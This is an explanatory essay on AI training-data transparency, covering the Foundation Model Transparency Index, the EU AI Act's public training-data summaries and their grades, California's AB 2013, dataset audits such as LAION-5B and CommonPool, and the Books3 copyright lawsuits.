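The average fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the method changed. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria. Much of the previous year's rise from 37 to 58 also came from a change in method, because companies had begun to submit reports and could disclose new information in them.

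Comparing the same companies over time helps a little. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six. Some changes are clear reductions in disclosure, whatever the criteria. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company that releases its model weights may still disclose little else. Among companies that release open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index did not score Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative or IFM, so it provides little evidence about fully open developers.

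Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to the industry body Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain nothing from a high one. If so, bad publicity at most discourages companies from ranking very low, and xAI and Midjourney apparently accepted very low ranks anyway. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest.

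### Europe's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, in addition to the confidential documentation that regulators can demand. The law's stated purpose for the summary, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes, is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights.

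Developers must use a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. The first part describes the developer, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, pages the developer crawled, data from users, and synthetic data. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

Open Future, which had proposed a more demanding version, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office replaced exact figures with broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which covers both Olmo 3's pre-training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens and a corpus 3,000 times smaller. For crawled pages, a large company lists only the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content it took.

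A newspaper will probably learn from such a list whether a company crawled its website, but a blogger whose site is outside the top tenth will not. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, observes that copyright holders cannot inspect a company's corpus, so the summary is their only routine source of information. He argues that the duty to publish it suits regulators' needs better than those of copyright holders.

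### Five summaries, none from the best-known developers

The duty took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for public summaries in January 2026 on the web, on developers' legal pages and in the places where developers post their models. They found five documents to assess, including Microsoft's file on Phi-4, which resembled the template but was not labelled a public summary.

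They turned the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer had given a contact address or named a dataset. Each answer earned 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions counted for more. They combined the scores into two overall marks, one for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people could find, understand and act on it).

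| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Only Phi-4 failed. The question on its form about whether Microsoft had trained on public data was answered with a statement that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

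The marks measure how well a developer completed the form, not how open its corpus is. Bria scored well partly because it trains only on licensed data, about which the template asks little. The assessors also could not check most of the answers. Readers can compare the Apertus summary with the published data, but a closed developer could get full marks for a false summary.

More importantly, the same team reported in March 2026, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary to assess. Google had instead described the data for Gemini 3 Pro in general terms in its model card, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes that description as an example of ignoring the template. Small teams had completed the template, so it is unlikely to have been too difficult for Google.

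### What changed when fines became possible

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, more than 30 of the requests went to companies that had published no summary and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. The companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and supply the missing summaries.

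The Commission did not name the developers it asked for information. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says such requests can precede a formal investigation. No fine seems to have followed by early December, which is unsurprising after three months.

Far more summaries exist now. The Dublin team publishes its grades on the AI Accountability Lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which lists 80 summaries. The team has graded 64 of them. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta have all published summaries. The table gives a selection.

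| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

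The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered. OpenAI, Google and xAI published no summaries in the first seven months of the duty, and all three published once the enforcement date was near. The companies may instead have needed time to work out what the template required, but Hugging Face and the Swiss team had not needed that long.

The summaries are mediocre, though. Of the 64 graded, 27 earned a D+ or worse for usefulness, including all those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, four are IBM's and two are Writer's. IBM and Writer are the top two companies in the transparency index. The laboratory calls the list preliminary, and it may have missed some published summaries. Still, a company can apparently do very well on a voluntary ranking without meeting a legal duty,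 so the ranking is a poor guide to who obeys the law.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even good summaries would not make companies accountable while they hide the practices, standards and reasons that shaped their datasets. For example, the teacher with the Somali stories might learn from a summary that a corpus came from Common Crawl, but not that a quality filter had removed the stories or why the developer chose that filter.

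### Disclosure laws in the United States

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe the datasets behind their publicly available generative AI systems. The descriptions can be general, but they must cover matters such as the sources of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law specifies no penalty or supervising agency, so it lacks the enforcement mechanism that seems to have prompted companies to act in Europe.

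xAI sued California to stop the law anyway. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, report that the company invoked free speech and intellectual property, and told the trial court that consumers don't care about training data. American courts often let governments require factual statements from companies about their products, as with food labels, but they treat other compelled speech more strictly. The case therefore turns partly on whether a description of a dataset resembles an ingredient list. xAI failed to block the law in the trial court and had appealed by July 2026.

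Whitmer and Rashkovich support the law and compare it to food labels. The comparison is good but limited, because a buyer can respond to a list of ingredients by choosing another product, while the people with most at stake in a training corpus are often not customers. xAI's objection to describing its data looks weaker now that it has filed a summary in Europe containing much of the same information.

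Nobody seems to have graded the Californian statements yet in the way the Dublin team graded the European ones. A requirement for a broad description is easy to meet, so readers would learn little from a count of the companies that posted something.

The newer state laws on advanced AI do not require companies to open their training pipelines. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues named data acquisition first among the subjects on which California lacked information, but SB 53, passed a few months later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as The Paypers described it in November 2026, will do the same from January 2027. These laws may well do more to prevent catastrophes, but they do not give novelists or privacy researchers any training data to search.

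### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Outsiders have sometimes gone through open data and found problems that needed a response. The clearest case involved LAION-5B, a German non-profit's public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on parts of it.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's list of image links included links to child sexual abuse material. Because he could not lawfully collect such images to view them, he used LAION's own safety scores to pick out suspicious links and sent these to services that compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed.

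LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024, after checking its list against those of child-protection groups, it published a cleaned version without 2,236 of the links. Around the same time, the company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model trained on the earlier data. People who had already downloaded the dataset or the model kept their copies.

This is about the most accountability that open data has produced. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that the public knows about the images only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. A closed developer that crawled the same pages might have trained on the same images without anyone finding out.

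It was also an unusually easy case. Possessing such images is a crime almost everywhere, so nobody had to argue about the standard, and experts already had a record of what to look for. Even so, the consequences were mostly embarrassment and repair work. They fell hardest on the non-profit that had published its list, although companies had used that list to build products.

### Passports and résumés in CommonPool

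DataComp CommonPool, which academics released in 2023, was a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of images and text from the web. In 2025 Rachel Hong and colleagues published an audit of a 0.1% sample. They found thousands of images of identity documents, including passports and credit cards, and more than 800 job applications that they could match to real people. They estimated that the full collection held hundreds of millions of images with personal information. CommonPool's makers had tried to protect privacy by using software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed about 102 million faces.

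The audit drew press coverage, but it does not appear to have led to a withdrawal like LAION's or to a penalty for anyone who trained on the data, even though its evidence was at least as strong as Thiel's and far more people were probably affected.

The difference is mostly legal. American privacy statutes tend to exempt public information, and Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption suits scraped data poorly, since a person who put a résumé online did not agree to its use in training. European law is stricter, but someone would have to learn that their passport was in the dataset and then complain to a regulator, and few people search 12.8 billion images for their own data.

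### Books3 and the authors' lawsuits

Disclosures about training data have also led to lawsuits against several developers. Much of this litigation involves Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate website. EleutherAI disclosed that it had included Books3 in the Pile, a public training corpus. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, published in February 2023, also listed Books3 among the training data.

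In July 2023 the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, citing the list of training data in its LLaMA paper, which included a collection of pirated books called Books3. A Danish anti-piracy group had the main public copy of Books3 taken down the following month, and *The Atlantic* then built a search tool that let authors check whether their books were in it. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. He stressed that the ruling covered only the writers in that case.

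The suit against Anthropic also began with a public dataset, since Anthropic had said in a research paper that it used the Pile, but it ended differently. According to Kochetkov, the court ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but acquiring and keeping pirated copies for a central library was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, a figure Wan and colleagues cite.

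Yet the disclosed dataset, Books3, earned the authors nothing directly, though it helped to start the case. The judge left it out of the class action because its records were too poor to identify the works reliably. The settlement covered books from two other pirate libraries. The authors won it with confidential evidence that the court made Anthropic hand over, and only then learned how much the company had downloaded from those libraries.

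Anthropic could afford a settlement, but disclosing training data can also expose developers with much less money to lawsuits. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, found one of his pictures through the LAION-5B dataset and sued LAION, the non-profit that released it. A Hamburg court dismissed his claim in 2024, holding that an exception for scientific research covered the copying. In 2025, two writers sued Apple over OpenELM, a family of small research models whose training sources Apple had published. Few people ever used OpenELM, and the plaintiffs would have had much less to cite if Apple had not disclosed those sources.

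### Whether lawsuits reduced disclosure

A developer who publishes its corpus gives any copyright holder a searchable record of what it used. Zingg and colleagues add that a model may attract more scrutiny if a government or another influential user adopts it. The cost of disclosing can be put roughly as

expected cost of disclosing = (q₁ − q₀) × L

where q₁ is the chance of losing or settling a suit after publishing, q₀ is the same chance for a developer who keeps quiet, and L is the price of losing. Suppose L is $1.5 billion and publication raises the chance by five percentage points. The expected cost is $75 million, or about 27 times what Ai2's largest Olmo 3 training run would cost at market prices. Very few companies would accept that in return for the goodwill of researchers.

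Some evidence fits this account closely. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published in July 2023, no longer named the datasets and said only that the text came from public sources. The timing proves little, because Meta must have written most of the paper before the book authors sued the company that month. An internal email that came out in court is better evidence. In it, a Meta manager discussing the use of the pirate library LibGen listed measures to limit the risk, including not disclosing that use.

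The transparency index supports the same conclusion. Scores rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, while the number of lawsuits was growing. But Wan and colleagues report that companies' new disclosures were mostly about human labour, computing power and the rules for using their models. This information would not help an author bring a copyright claim.

Other evidence suggests that lawsuits only partly explain companies' secrecy. OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data in March 2023, before any authors had sued it, citing competition and safety. Companies also stopped publishing information unrelated to copyright, such as AI21's energy figures. Blankvoort and colleagues blame both competition and a wish to avoid liability. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, since companies under similar pressures behave so differently.

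One weakness of that last argument is that companies under the same law face different risks. A company that trained mainly on licensed or permitted text has less to hide. IBM and the Swiss team may disclose more partly because they expect disclosure to harm them less. This would be a good result, as long as careful developers are not the only ones whose mistakes outsiders can find.

Fear of lawsuits therefore probably explains much of the secrecy about data, but less of the secrecy in general. It also changes what open developers train on. Zingg and colleagues note that some publish only most of their data, which lets them use proprietary text that its owners would not allow them to release. The withheld text is then the part that outsiders would most want to examine.

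### Protecting disclosers, or binding everyone

Lawmakers could reduce liability for developers who publish, for example by capping damages for those that release their full corpus, respect opt-outs and remove works on request. American copyright law already offers websites something similar if they take down infringing material when its owner complains. A cap would have helped OpenELM and probably would have encouraged other developers to follow its example.

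But removal works better for datasets than for models, because a developer cannot reliably delete a book from finished weights the way LAION could delete 2,236 links from a list. Authors would also object, with some reason, that the cap puts the burden of everyone else's transparency on them. The cap seems fairer for non-profit research models than for products with millions of paying users.

The alternative is to raise q₀, so that staying silent no longer protects developers. The European Commission asked for views on several ways to do this in a consultation that closed on 3 November 2026. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists stricter record-keeping, independent audits, disclosure to courts, and a rebuttable presumption of use linked to the existing transparency duties. Under such a presumption, a court would assume a developer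 had trained on a work unless the developer showed otherwise. The Commission says it has not settled on any of these.

In the United States, senators have proposed a narrower version in the TRAIN Act. It would let copyright holders subpoena a company's training records if they believe in good faith that the company used their work. If the company refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work.

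A presumption that a work was used in training would favor open developers, because a developer with a public corpus could answer most claims by inviting the author to search it. A closed developer would have to open its records to a court or lose. However, proving that a work is absent from trillions of tokens is expensive, and a small company without good records might settle claims that have no merit. Applying the presumption only to developers that had failed to publish an adequate summary of their training data would address much of this problem. It would also give the European template a consequence for individual authors, which it now lacks.

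Neither remedy works if the published corpus differs from the one used in training. A developer that could cap its damages or rebut a presumption by publishing would have a stronger motive to leave out pirated books, so these laws would need checks on training that so far exist only for small models.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The cases above are a poor sample because they are only the ones that became known. Many disclosures probably led to nothing, and nobody wrote about them. A better study would start from the disclosures instead of the scandals. Researchers could take every fully open model and every graded European summary from 2025 and 2026 and record whether an outsider raised a specific complaint about it, whether the developer replied, and whether anything changed. They would then do the same for closed models from those years. If complaints about open pipelines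 got answers more often than complaints about closed ones, that would support the case for publication.

The AI Office is well placed to supply part of this. According to Mätzler, it has launched one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. It could report each year how many complaints relied on a public summary and how many came from people inside companies. It could also publish the outcome of its August requests, which would help show whether the law had made any company change a dataset or pay an author, or had only produced summaries that earned D grades.

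Testing whether fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure requires a change in the law that affects some developers and not others. An American ruling for or against xAI would not be enough, because AB 2013 requires so little. A European presumption of use would be much better. Researchers could use the same criteria before and after it to measure how much companies disclosed about their data, and compare any change with their disclosures about energy or safety, which the presumption would not affect. If companies disclosed more about their data but not about energy or safety, fear of lawsuits had been holding them back. If they kept their data closed even when silence counted against them in court, they must value the secrecy for other reasons.
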